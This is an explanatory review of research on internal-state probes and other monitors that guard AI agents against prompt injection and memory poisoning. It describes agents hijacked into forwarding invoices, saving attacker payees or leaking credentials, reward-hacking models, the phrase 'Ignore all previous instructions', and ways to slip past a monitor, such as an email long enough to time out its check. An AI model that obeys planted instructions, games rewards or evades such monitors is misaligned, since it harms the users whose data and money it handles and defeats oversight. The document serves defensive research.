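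On unfamiliar tools from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the Tool-Need probes agreed with the labels on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma without retraining. The Tool-Risk probes agreed on only 46.6% and 43.7%. In one stock-trading task, the GPT-OSS Tool-Risk probe rated all five steps high risk, including looking up the details of an order, and many users would probably turn off a monitor that did this.

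### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns an activation vector into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The verbaliser takes a single vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor gets only the description and has to produce a vector $\hat{h}$ close to the original. Training rewards the pair for making the difference small, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

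$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The NLA's descriptions can provide useful leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly presented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

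But the descriptions can also be false. For instance, they may name a king who isn't mentioned in a passage about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually had the right theme, and that a claim was more likely to be true when it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true either. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA whose training started from implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

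NLAs have performed poorly as gates so far. Sinha's text classifier, trained on NLA descriptions, scored 0.570 on the same task where his logistic probe had scored 0.853. Its scores also varied between repeat runs because the verbaliser's word choice is partly random. Writing a description takes far more computation than a dot product. An NLA makes more sense as an aid for someone reviewing a call that the harness has already held, provided the reviewer checks its claims against the thread.

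### Two detectors aimed at attacks

Zhu and colleagues built a detector to stop an agent that an indirect prompt injection has hijacked. A logistic probe scores the model's internal representations at the point where the tool's result enters the prompt, and the detector blocks the next action if the score is above a threshold. They tested it on recorded runs of simulated banking tasks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 85.7% to 100% of hijacked runs, depending on the model.

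The probe worked less well when it read the model later, at the point where the model commits to a function call. Detection on Qwen3-14B dropped from 97.1% to 53.0%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that forecasts improve closer to the act, because the two results come from different comparisons. Three of the nine models obeyed the injection every time, so their safe examples must have come from runs without one. A probe can separate runs with an injection from runs without one by detecting the injected text, which is easiest where that text arrives.

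Chauhan and Revankar's check is designed to detect an agent that is about to reveal a credential. It measures how far the activations in the last quarter of the layers deviate from those on harmless prompts, and a small neural network turns the deviations into a score. If the score is high, the system stops the model before it writes anything. Other parts of the system plant fake credentials, check the output for them, and keep a running estimate of how much has leaked over a conversation.

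On Qwen-7B, the activation detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. In a test on a mixture of attacks, the detector alone caught 88%, the whole system caught 94%, and the version without activations caught 71%. The authors describe these as controlled laboratory results. They also say the prototype has a severe blind spot because it doesn't cover credentials passed in tool-call arguments. Anyone using it to protect tool calls would have to add a check on the arguments before the harness sends them.

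### The email example from start to finish

Here is how the harness might handle the office manager's assistant. The thresholds are only illustrative.

```
function handle(prompt, output, capture):
    if output is a reply:
        return check_reply(output)

    call = output.tool_call
    if call.tool in ["open_message", "search_calendar"]:
        return run(call)

    try, for at most 200 milliseconds:
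        require capture.prompt_hash == hash(prompt)
        require capture.model_version == probe.model_version
        h = capture.vector(layer = 40, token = last token of prompt)
        require every number in h is finite
        score = sigmoid(dot(w, h) + b)
    if that fails:
        log("no score", call)
        return hold(call, "The safety check is unavailable")

    log(score, call)
    if score >= 0.90:  return refuse(call)
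    if score >= 0.50:  return hold(call, "Please review this action")
    return run(call)
```

The harness lets the model open the supplier thread without a check. When the model then writes the call to forward the invoices, the saved vector gives a score of 0.94, so the harness refuses the call. The harness adds a message to the prompt saying the call did not run, and the model can go on to write the summary. However, the outsider's paragraph is still in the prompt, so the model may try the call again. After a second refusal, the harness might end the turn or remove the thread.

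The call to save the new payee scores 0.81, and the harness holds it. The office manager sees the exact note, doesn't recognise the account and rejects it. On another day she asks the assistant to send the invoices to her accountant. That call scores 0.72, so she has to approve something she just requested. The call that sends her contacts to an address planted in a calendar invitation scores 0.38, so it runs without her approval.

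*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* suggests using two thresholds, a lenient one that sends a call to review and a strict one that halts the agent. The reviewer should have information that the probe lacked. The office manager does, because she knows whom she pays. If she approves a call, the harness must execute that same call with the same arguments.

The monitor will sometimes return no score, for example because the server is overloaded or someone updated the model without refitting the probe. The harness can then fail open (run the call anyway) or fail closed (hold or refuse it). Failing open keeps the assistant working, but it lets an attacker get past the check without fooling the probe. They could, for example, send an email long enough to make the capture time out.

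The pseudocode fails closed for every call it checks. This is reasonable for an email, which can't be unsent, or a note that will influence later sessions. It would be excessive for a draft that the user can delete, so the harness could run that call and record that it had no score. Failing closed also requires someone to deal with the held calls. If the assistant works overnight, an outage at midnight may leave every email unsent until the office manager arrives in the morning.

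## Does the probe detect the planted instruction or the decision to obey it?

Two papers from the summer of 2026 report probe results that seem to contradict each other. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe can tell whether an agent has just read a planted instruction, with an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar attacks. *Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports three negative results. According to Sinha, one of its readouts perfectly separated two sets of examples the researchers had constructed (AUROC 1.000). It then flagged none of the 143 contexts they audited just before the model's turn, and none of 342 other cases where the model went on to act unsafely. Their best probe for future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801.

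Both results can be right because they concern different events. The office manager's assistant is exposed to the planted instruction as soon as the harness adds the supplier thread, which contains the outsider's paragraph, to its prompt. It commits to obeying only if it writes the call that forwards the invoices, and it may well ignore the paragraph and write the summary instead. A probe that detects exposure gives a high score in both cases, so a harness that refused calls based on that score would block a lot of legitimate work.

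### How Dong and colleagues measured exposure

AgentDojo simulates four applications: banking, travel booking, Slack and an office workspace with email, a calendar and files. Dong and colleagues combined these with six attacks and four versions of the agent's standing instructions. One attack doesn't work in the office workspace, which leaves 92 combinations. They trained their probes on eight of them and set aside 16 in which the application, the attack and the instructions were all new to the probe. Each time the model was about to reply, they recorded its activation vector at the end of the prompt. They labelled the vector positive if the latest tool result contained an injected attack, whatever the model did next.

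On those 16 combinations, the probes had AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight models, the largest of which was Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's layer by its score on these same test cases. Still, a GLM-5.2 probe trained on only one combination reached 0.944, and a Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks.

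The same study contains good evidence that exposure to a planted instruction is distinct from obedience to it. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted text and kept the versions that hijacked the agent. The probes detected these with AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. The activations therefore contained information about the attack, but the agents obeyed it anyway, which Dong and colleagues call a knowledge–action gap. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, give a breakdown from the same work, covering 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but didn't act defensively. In another 30.9%, it never discussed the risk.

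The choice of label also affects when the probe raises an alarm. Suppose the assistant opens the supplier thread and then three harmless messages. The training label is negative because the latest tool result is harmless, even though the outsider's paragraph is still in the prompt. If the assistant then forwards the invoices, nothing in this kind of probe's training would lead it to raise an alarm.

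### Why the safe examples matter so much

Every unsafe case in a prompt-injection experiment contains both a planted instruction and a harmful call. What a probe learns from them depends on which safe cases the researcher compares them with.

| Safe cases used in training | What sets the unsafe cases apart | What the probe may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs, with no attack | The planted instruction and the harmful call | Exposure, commitment or both |
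| Clean runs and runs where the model resisted an attack | Always the harmful call, sometimes the planted instruction | Depends on the mixture and the model |
| Only runs where the model resisted an attack | The harmful call | Commitment, or something that goes along with it |

If a probe's only safe training examples are runs without a planted instruction, training would not penalise it for flagging an attack that the model ignores.

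Sinha tested this on 280 cases from AgentDojo's office workspace, using Qwen2.5-7B. Forty cases were clean, and the other 240 paired each of 40 user tasks with each of six attacker goals. In one attacked case, the user asked for the date of the next yoga class, text planted in the calendar told the assistant to send an email first, and Qwen wrote the call to send it. Sinha counted a case as unsafe if Qwen's first tool call named a tool that served the attacker's goal. By this rule, Qwen obeyed the planted instruction in 141 of the attacked cases and did not in the other 99.

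Each case had three steps, and the harmful call came at the third, so a monitor could raise an alarm at most two steps early. Sinha first trained a centroid probe in the usual way, with the unsafe cases in one group and all the others in the other. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the call, but it also flagged all 99 attacked cases in which Qwen did nothing wrong and 18 of the 40 clean cases. It ranked every resisted attack above every clean case (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC was 0.672 for predicting from the first two steps which attacked cases would turn unsafe.

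A single AUROC for the whole set hides this, because it averages over pairs that involve different kinds of safe case. With all three steps included, the probe's AUROC was 0.629 for unsafe cases against resisted ones. If we assume that it ranked unsafe cases above clean ones perfectly too, then its overall AUROC should be

$$\frac{99}{139}\times 0.629+\frac{40}{139}\times 1.000=0.736$$

which is the figure Sinha reports. With 99 clean cases and 40 resisted ones, the same probe would have scored 0.893. It would have looked much better without being any better at predicting obedience.

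### Training on attacked cases only

Sinha then dropped the clean cases and trained new probes to separate the 141 attacks that Qwen obeyed from the 99 it resisted, using only activations from before the harmful call. As reported earlier, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.763 (centroid) and 0.853 (logistic), both higher than the 0.672 of the probe trained on the mixed cases. So the activations contained information about whether Qwen would obey, and the original probe missed much of it because of its training examples.

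The prediction was about as good two steps before the call (0.878) as one step before it (0.871). Sinha also checked whether the probe had merely learned that some attacker goals work better than others. He left each of the six goals out of training in turn, and the logistic probe scored between 0.81 and 0.95 on the omitted goal.

However, a classifier that uses only the visible text, not the activations, did just as well. It fits a logistic regression to counts of words and word pairs, giving less weight to those that appear in many cases. Its AUROC was 0.855 on the ordinary split and 0.780 on the stricter one, which keeps each user task's cases together. The logistic probe scored 0.795 on the stricter split, a difference well within the noise. A weaker text classifier, naive Bayes, scored 0.793 on the ordinary split and 0.673 on the stricter one. If Sinha had tested only naive Bayes, he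 would have concluded that activations had a sizeable advantage.

Activations were more useful for detecting exposure. The probe trained on the mixed cases separated resisted attacks from clean cases perfectly, while the two text classifiers scored 0.908 and 0.790. But reading activations wasn't the only way to do well, since Qwen itself scored 0.985 when Sinha showed it the same text and asked how likely the text was to contain an injection.

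Sinha also asked Qwen how likely it was to comply. Its AUROC for forecasting its own next action was only 0.615. On other attack templates it was 0.442, which is worse than guessing, though the uncertainty interval includes 0.5. A language model used as a guard could therefore look nearly perfect when tested only on attacked and clean examples, while predicting poorly whether the agent will obey. The result may not extend to stronger models, as Sinha tested only a 7-billion-parameter model judging itself.

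These results suggest one explanation for the failures that Fomin and colleagues reported. If training examples differ in how the researchers built them, a probe may learn to recognise the situation and be of little use for predicting the action. Sinha reproduced that pattern in his own data, then improved the prediction by changing the training examples. He didn't rerun Fomin and colleagues' experiments, so he hasn't confirmed that this explains their failures. The word "negative" also overstates the difference between the two sets of results. Fomin and colleagues' best probe for future behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801, and Sinha's logistic probe had 0.795 on the stricter split, although the tasks were different.

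### Two more models

Sinha repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, two open models from other developers. Each faced 480 attacks, of which Mistral obeyed 167 and OLMo obeyed 201.

| AUROC | Qwen | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probe trained on unsafe cases against all others* | | | |
| Ranks resisted attacks above clean cases | 1.000 | 0.282 | 0.957 |
| Ranks obeyed attacks above resisted ones | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.785 |
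| *Trained on attacked cases only* | | | |
| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.896 | 0.912 |
| Logistic probe, user tasks kept apart | 0.795 | 0.856 | 0.905 |
| Word counts | 0.855 | 0.945 | 0.921 |
| Word counts, user tasks kept apart | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.905 |

The 0.282 for Mistral means that the probe tended to score clean cases higher than attacks the model had resisted. This is odd for an attack detector, but the training data can explain it. Of the 353 safe cases, 313 were resisted attacks, so the probe could do well by giving resisted attacks low scores, and training did little to constrain its scores on the 40 clean cases. On OLMo, the same procedure produced a probe that tracked both exposure and commitment. The overall AUROC alone does not distinguish between these two kinds of probe.

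Training the probe on attacked cases gave a usable signal on all three models. The word-count classifier did about as well as the probe on Qwen and OLMo. On Mistral, the probe scored somewhat higher when user tasks were kept separate, 0.856 against 0.806.

### New attacks and a new application

A monitor also has to work on attacks that its designer didn't collect. Sinha took the Qwen monitors trained on the 240 office attacks and tested them on four other attack templates and on the travel application.

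| AUROC for predicting obedience | Logistic probe | Centroid probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 240 attacks, held-out cases | 0.853 | 0.763 | 0.855 |
| Same 240 attacks, user tasks kept apart | 0.795 | 0.747 | 0.780 |
| Four other attack templates | 0.572 | 0.756 | 0.794 |
| Travel application | 0.684 | 0.837 | 0.717 |

The logistic probe scored higher than the centroid probe on familiar cases but lost most of its value on the new templates, probably because it had fitted details of the original attacks that didn't carry over. The centroid probe was much steadier, so Sinha made it his main monitor, though he acknowledges that he chose it after seeing these results. The results also rest on only 33 obeyed attacks among the new templates and 15 in the travel application. When he pooled the two sets, the centroid probe scored 0.724 and the word counts scored 0.723.

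All of this comes from 7-billion-parameter models and one benchmark. Each model wrote its next action for a recorded situation, and the action was never executed. Qwen obeyed no attacks in the banking and Slack applications, so the evidence on Qwen comes from the other two applications. Sinha's attackers didn't know about the monitor and didn't try to evade it.

Sinha also defines commitment narrowly, based only on which tool the model selects. If the office manager asks the assistant to pay the supplier and the outsider's paragraph changes the account number, his label doesn't cover the attack, because the assistant calls the right tool with the wrong account.

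### Other studies that separate attacks by outcome

Several other groups have also found that probes detect the presence of a planted instruction better than they predict whether the attack succeeds. According to Gupta and Tembey, Dong and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on Qwen3-8B. Probes trained on whether the model was exposed to the planted instruction scored between 0.959 and 0.976 on held-out data, and probes trained on whether the attack succeeded scored between 0.825 and 0.891. Success may be harder to predict because the decision to obey still depends on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet.

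Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a monitor with a separate probe for each question. It reads the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a layer (called a head) draws on each earlier token. For every head, they compute how the attention divides between the developer's instructions and the outside data:

$$\rho=\frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}}+S_{\text{data}}}$$

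$S_{\text{ins}}$ is the total weight on the instructions and $S_{\text{data}}$ the total weight on the data. A ratio near 0 means that the head puts most of its weight on the data. One probe uses these ratios to predict whether an injection is present. The other, trained only on attacked inputs, predicts whether the model will follow the injection. The system rejects an input only if both scores are high.

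The presence probe achieved a perfect AUROC on all six models tested. But Gupta and Tembey report that, among attacked inputs, its score predicted whether the attack succeeded with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a probe trained to predict success. On Qwen3-8B, the two probes used mostly different attention heads. About ten heads were enough to detect presence, while predicting success typically took between 100 and 300.

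In a test where Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of a text, a monitor that used only the presence probe rejected every attack the model would have resisted. With both probes, the system rejected between 0% and 12.4% of them, depending on the developer's prompt. It let through successful attacks amounting to at most 3.8% of all attacks. That figure slightly overstates the system's safety, because most of the attacks would have failed anyway. With one of the prompts, only 43 of 500 attacks would have succeeded, and the system let about nine of those through. The tasks were also limited to simple text work, such as translation and summarisation, with no tool calls.

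Gupta and Tembey compared five internal-state methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They scored successful and failed attacks separately against the same 1,000 harmless inputs. On Qwen, PIShield, which is trained to detect whether an injection is present, had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction, showed the reverse, with 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. The same pattern appeared on Gemma.

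One plausible reason is that an obvious attack is easy both to detect and to resist. "Ignore all previous instructions" stands out, and many models now refuse it. A quieter instruction that looks like part of the task may leave a weaker trace and work better. If so, an exposure detector would be weakest on the attacks most likely to succeed. But the attacks also differed in wording, length and type, and Gupta and Tembey say these differences could explain part of the result. Training a probe on exposure also doesn't always produce this weakness. The exposure probe of Dong and colleagues, which Gupta and Tembey included in their study, did better on successful attacks than on failed ones on both models (0.873 against 0.812 on Qwen).

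### Does an exposure probe even detect exposure?

A probe trained to detect planted instructions may partly be detecting something else, as Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They trained probes on six open models with the pipeline of Dong and colleagues. They then tried to match the results, without using the text or the activations, with a classifier that used seven simple numbers, such as how many messages the conversation contained and how long the latest tool output was. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98.

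This was possible because the benchmark's injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. The safe examples in the standard training data come from other points in the same attacked runs, so a probe can tell the two groups apart partly by when each reading was taken. Dong and colleagues had argued that their probes relied less on such shortcuts as the training set grew, because the gap between training and held-out scores narrowed. Kale and Vishwanath reply that held-out scores can't reveal a shortcut present in both the training and held-out data.

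A better test compares each attack with the same moment of the same task without the planted text. On this test, the standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, so the probe had learned something about injections, but less than the 0.99 suggested. At its default threshold, it also flagged 90% of harmless notes that looked like instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. This fits an earlier finding by Dong and colleagues, who looked for statements that best matched what their probes were tracking. On Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond.

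Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data. In applications the probe had trained on, the median AUROC against clean twins rose to 0.98, and far fewer harmless cases set off an alarm. In new applications, the gain was small, from 0.90 to 0.92. The labels still mark only whether the model was exposed to a planted instruction, so the new data made the probes better at detecting exposure but did not train them to predict obedience.

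The probe in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, the study of screen-reading agents, still scored 0.997 when the researchers compared attacked and clean runs at the same step. Timing therefore doesn't explain its suspiciously high score, and the text on the screen remains the likelier shortcut. The AUROC was 0.771 when the attack came through a tool's output. The study used only 80 runs, 20 of them in the test set.

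### The model may simply be about to use a tool

A further problem, which also affects commitment probes, is that models' activations contain a lot of information about tool use even without an attack. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes predicted whether a request needed a tool with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96 on six models. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), a probe could also predict whether the model would actually call one.

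Suppose the office manager's assistant has opened the thread and only needs to write the summary. Its next output is a reply in a clean run and a tool call in a hijacked one. A probe trained on these runs could score well just by detecting that a tool call is coming, but it would then raise a false alarm whenever the office manager asked for something that needed a tool.

Training only on attacked cases doesn't necessarily solve this. By Sinha's definition, every unsafe case ends in a tool call, while a model that resists an attack may just reply to the user. A more demanding comparison would include resisted attacks where the model then calls a different tool for the user, and clean runs where the user asks for the same action, such as forwarding the invoices to her accountant.

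Even a probe that predicts the right tool may be detecting the topic of the request, since a request about invoices makes an invoice tool likely, whoever wrote it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that a separate text encoder, given only the request, identified the tool about as well as the model's activations did.

### What the agent is able to do

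A risky internal state can lead to harm only if the environment offers a way to act on it. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied this in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, using reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without properly doing it. They modified a text-based household game so that an agent could choose an easy grader or falsely claim to have finished. They fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on harmless data, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two, and scored each version's activations for signs of reward hacking.

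The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average activation score, 0.966, but took an exploitative action in just 1.9% of steps. One version trained on a mixture scored lower, 0.894, and exploited the game in 45.0% of steps.

Wilhelm and Kao then tried to predict the next action. For undesirable actions in general, the activation score alone had an AUROC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next word and facts about the situation, such as the previous action and the actions available, raised it to 0.667. For explicit exploits, the activation score alone reached 0.769, and the same additions lowered it slightly to 0.756. However, there were only 184 exploits in 7,322 steps, and results on two other model families were less clear.

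A prompt injection can't make an assistant email the invoices if the assistant has no tool for sending email, however high the probe's score is. Before acting on the score, the harness can check which tools are available, what the proposed call does and where the data would go.

There is some causal evidence that comparing obeyed and resisted attacks finds something relevant to behaviour. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used hijacked and resisted runs from AgentDojo to estimate a direction in the model's activations, then edited the activations along it. Edits just before the action or at the planted text made attacks succeed less often, while edits at random positions had little effect.

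### When detecting exposure is enough

An exposure detector is still useful when the response to an alarm is mild. When their detector raised an alarm, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage into the model's reasoning, reminding it to watch for injected instructions. The reminder stays on for the next three turns, which partly compensates for the detector's label covering only the latest tool result. On a difficult set of attacks, the success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. On Qwen3.5-27B it fell from 34.6% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed dropped from 92.4% to 89.7%. Inserting the passage at every turn, instead of only after an alarm, lowered that share to 82.4%.

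The advantage over simpler methods varied by model, though. On Qwen3.5-27B, adding a plain text reminder to every tool result worked almost as well and required no access to activations. It reduced successful attacks to 0.1% and kept ordinary task completion at 89.0%. On Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of attacks still succeeded with the reminder.

An exposure detector also suits the first stage of a cascade, where flagging attacks that the agent would have ignored is acceptable, and the first half of a two-part check like *BASIS*. Sinha trained his commitment probes only on attacked cases and didn't measure their false alarm rate on clean traffic, so such a probe would need either an exposure check that runs first or its own tests on clean runs.

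An exposure detector is much less suitable as the sole reason to refuse a call. As models get better at resisting injections, a larger share of its alarms concern attacks that would have failed. The three most resistant models that Dong and colleagues tested obeyed 1.6% of attacks on average. If the detector flagged every attack on such a model and the harness refused the next call each time, more than 98% of those refusals would interrupt an agent that wasn't going to obey. The office manager would lose her summary because of a paragraph her assistant had already ignored, though she might still want to know that somebody had planted it.

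## Can the same check protect what an agent writes to its memory?

Unlike a bad tool call, a bad memory write can steer many later sessions, but only if the false memory is stored, loaded and then acted on. The attack's overall success rate is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{loaded} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{loaded})$$

*Hidden in Memory* measures each of these rates. It pairs 700 documents, including emails, news articles and legal filings, with false memories that an attacker might want stored. Of these memories, 500 concern the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and the other 200 would steer what the agent does later. A write counted only if the stored memory kept the attacker's meaning.

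When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it stored the false memory in 99.8% of the 500 cases and 91.5% of the 200. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in 64.2% and 6.5% of them, respectively. The researchers then put false memories into new sessions with six models. On tasks related to the memory, the agents carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of cases once the memory was in the prompt. On unrelated tasks, they did so in 6% to 17%.

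The range of 60% to 89% leaves out failed writes and failed retrievals. For GPT-5.5 on related tasks, the paper's end-to-end analysis gives

$$0.790 \times 0.987 \times 0.833 = 0.65$$

and the same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives 3%. The false payee belongs with the related tasks, because the assistant will load it just when the office manager asks to pay that supplier.

### How long a bad memory lasts

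Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed false memories over many sessions. They strung tasks from AgentDojo into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, with all the tasks in a sequence drawn from one application. They planted an instruction once, in a single tool result in the first session, and let the agent carry on. Each sequence ran with five open-source memory systems, which write to memory after a session ends. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

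| Memory system | Stored after the first session | Loaded in later sessions | Later tasks that served the attacker | The same, with an attack tuned to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways an attack can survive. In persistence, the original entry stays in memory and a later session loads it. In propagation, later writes create new entries that contain the attack. For example, if the assistant pays the outsider because of its note and the memory system records the payment, two memories now point to the wrong account. With A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that loaded the attack loaded at least one of these later copies, and the tuned attack raised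 this to 63%. The researchers suggest that several memories that agree can make the instruction look like established practice.

A fuller memory weakens the attack. In a harder test, the researchers first loaded each system with about fifty sessions of ordinary conversation and then ran tasks from all four applications. The attack influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta, but with Memora it succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs.

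### The agent may not be the writer

An internal-state monitor must read the model that makes the decision. When the agent saves notes with a memory tool, the agent's own model makes that decision.

A separate memory manager may write the entries instead of the agent, sometimes after the session has finished. The harness can still refuse an entry that the manager proposes, but the agent's activations no longer come from the model that writes it. In *Hidden in Memory*, this arrangement made attacks harder without stopping them. For the 200 memories meant to steer later actions, the write rate fell from 91.5% to 46.5% with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and from 88.5% to 82.5% with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

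A separate manager also changes what a probe on the agent needs to detect. In the A-MEM runs with the untuned attack, the memory system stored at least part of the planted instruction 98.9% of the time, but the agent carried it out in that first session only 25.3% of the time. Because the instruction entered memory without the agent obeying it in nearly three quarters of the runs, a probe for commitment could predict the agent's behaviour perfectly and still give no warning about the memory.

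An exposure probe would be more useful here. If it raised an alarm when the agent read the supplier thread, the harness could withhold the thread from the manager. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, so this is only a plausible design. The alternative is to probe the manager's own model, which requires white-box access and new training examples.

### What the probes in the memory experiment detected

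*Hidden in Memory* also tests probes on six open models, different from the six in its attack tests. The researchers made two poisoned versions of each of 125 documents, one with the attacker's text at the end and one with it at a random position. They ran the original and both poisoned versions through each model and averaged the activations over the tokens of the user's question, which the model processes before it writes anything.

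The best method compressed each averaged vector to 64 numbers and modelled the spread of the clean and poisoned groups separately. Using a single layer, it reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model. The middle and later layers generally worked best. Probes trained with the attacker's text at the end did almost as well when that text appeared elsewhere, with AUROC changing by less than 0.005.

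In this experiment, every poisoned document is a positive example, whether or not the model wrote anything to memory. A probe can therefore score well without predicting bad writes. GPT-OSS-20B made no bad writes after reading 250 poisoned documents, yet its best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.98. Across all six models, 501 of 1,500 attempts to plant a memory succeeded, so about two thirds of the positive examples led to no bad write.

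This matters less if the harness checks the probe only when a write is pending. GPT-OSS-20B would then have triggered few alarms, since it hardly ever had a reason to save anything. A write that follows a poisoned document is also suspicious in itself. But the harness still has to let legitimate writes through. The negative examples were ordinary documents with ordinary questions, with no legitimate saves described among them, so we don't know how often the probe would block the agent from saving a payee the office manager had dictated.

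The worry is realistic because both users and attackers say "please remember this", and harmless instructions also set off the exposure probe that Kale and Vishwanath tested. *Hidden in Memory* includes 70 direct requests to save something, but uses them to test defensive instructions in the prompt, not the probes. The appendix also doesn't specify whether the three versions of each document were all in the training data or all in the test data. If they weren't, the AUROCs could be too high.

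The paper examines commitment most closely through an analysis of attention. On average, models gave the attacker's text more attention when the bad write succeeded than when it failed. With that text at the end of the document, Gemma-4-26B's average attention weight on it was 0.0008 in successful cases and 0.0005 in failed ones. GPT-OSS-20B also averaged 0.0005 and never made the write. These averages cover the tokens the model generates, so the measurement isn't available before it starts generating, and the paper gives no AUROC for individual cases. A better test would train a probe on poisoned documents alone to separate the 501 successes from the 999 failures, much as Sinha did for tool calls.

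The researchers also asked whether a probe trained on one model would work on another. After they projected both models' activations into a shared set of coordinates, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing. They then looked for the rotation $R$ that best lines up the first model's activations, $X_s$, with the second model's, $X_t$:

$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X_s R - X_t \rVert_F$$

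With this alignment, almost all pairs of models scored between 0.74 and 0.85. Probes trained directly on the second model scored between 0.77 and 0.88 in the same test. So the models seem to represent poisoned documents in partly similar ways. The practical benefit is limited, because finding the rotation requires activations from both models, and someone who can run these documents through the second model could usually train a probe on it directly.

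The evidence for memory writes is much thinner than for tool calls. For tool calls, several groups have compared attacks the model obeyed with attacks it resisted, and Sinha tested his probes on new attacks and a new application. The memory experiment used 125 documents. It shows that a poisoned document can be detected from the model's activations, but not that a probe can tell a bad write from a good one.

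### The payee note under three checks

Suppose the harness can use a probe like the one above, a content check that reads the proposed note, and a source label. A source label is a tag that the harness attaches to a note to record where the information came from. These are the results we might expect:

| What happens | Probe for poisoned documents | Content check on the note | Source label |
|---|---|---|---|
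| The outsider's paragraph makes the assistant save the new account | High score | Looks like any payee | Outside email |
| The assistant ignores the paragraph, and the office manager dictates a courier's account details | Probably a high score, since the paragraph is still in the prompt | Looks like any payee | User, if the harness can separate her words from the thread |
| A fraudster posing as the supplier writes that its bank details have changed, and the office manager asks the assistant to save them | Probably a low score, since nothing in the email instructs the assistant | Looks like any payee | Outside email |
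| The supplier really has changed banks, and the office manager asks the assistant to save the details | Probably a low score | Looks like any payee | Outside email |

The last two rows are identical, and the text of the notes would be too. None of these checks can show whether an account belongs to the supplier, so the office manager would have to phone the supplier on a number she already had.

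A content check does better if it also reads the document the note came from. *Hidden in Memory* tested language models as document scanners, and Gemma-4-26B caught at least 99.9% of planted instructions with no false alarms on clean documents. These figures can't be compared directly with the probe's because the scanner tests used different attack texts from the main experiments. A scanner would also find no instruction in the third row, where the fraudster only states a false fact.

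Only the source label makes the fraudster's email a reason for caution. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store information from permission to let it influence a later action. The harness could save the new account as a claim from an email and refuse to use it for payments until the office manager confirmed it. A genuine change of bank would then have to wait for one phone call, which seems an acceptable delay.

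Labels are difficult to assign when the model writes the note. The harness can identify which words the office manager typed, but the model composes the note from everything in the prompt. A cautious rule would mark every note written after the thread arrived as coming from outside, including the courier's details that she dictated. Information-flow rules formalise this kind of tracking. If a memory manager merges entries, the merged entry should keep the least trusted of their labels.

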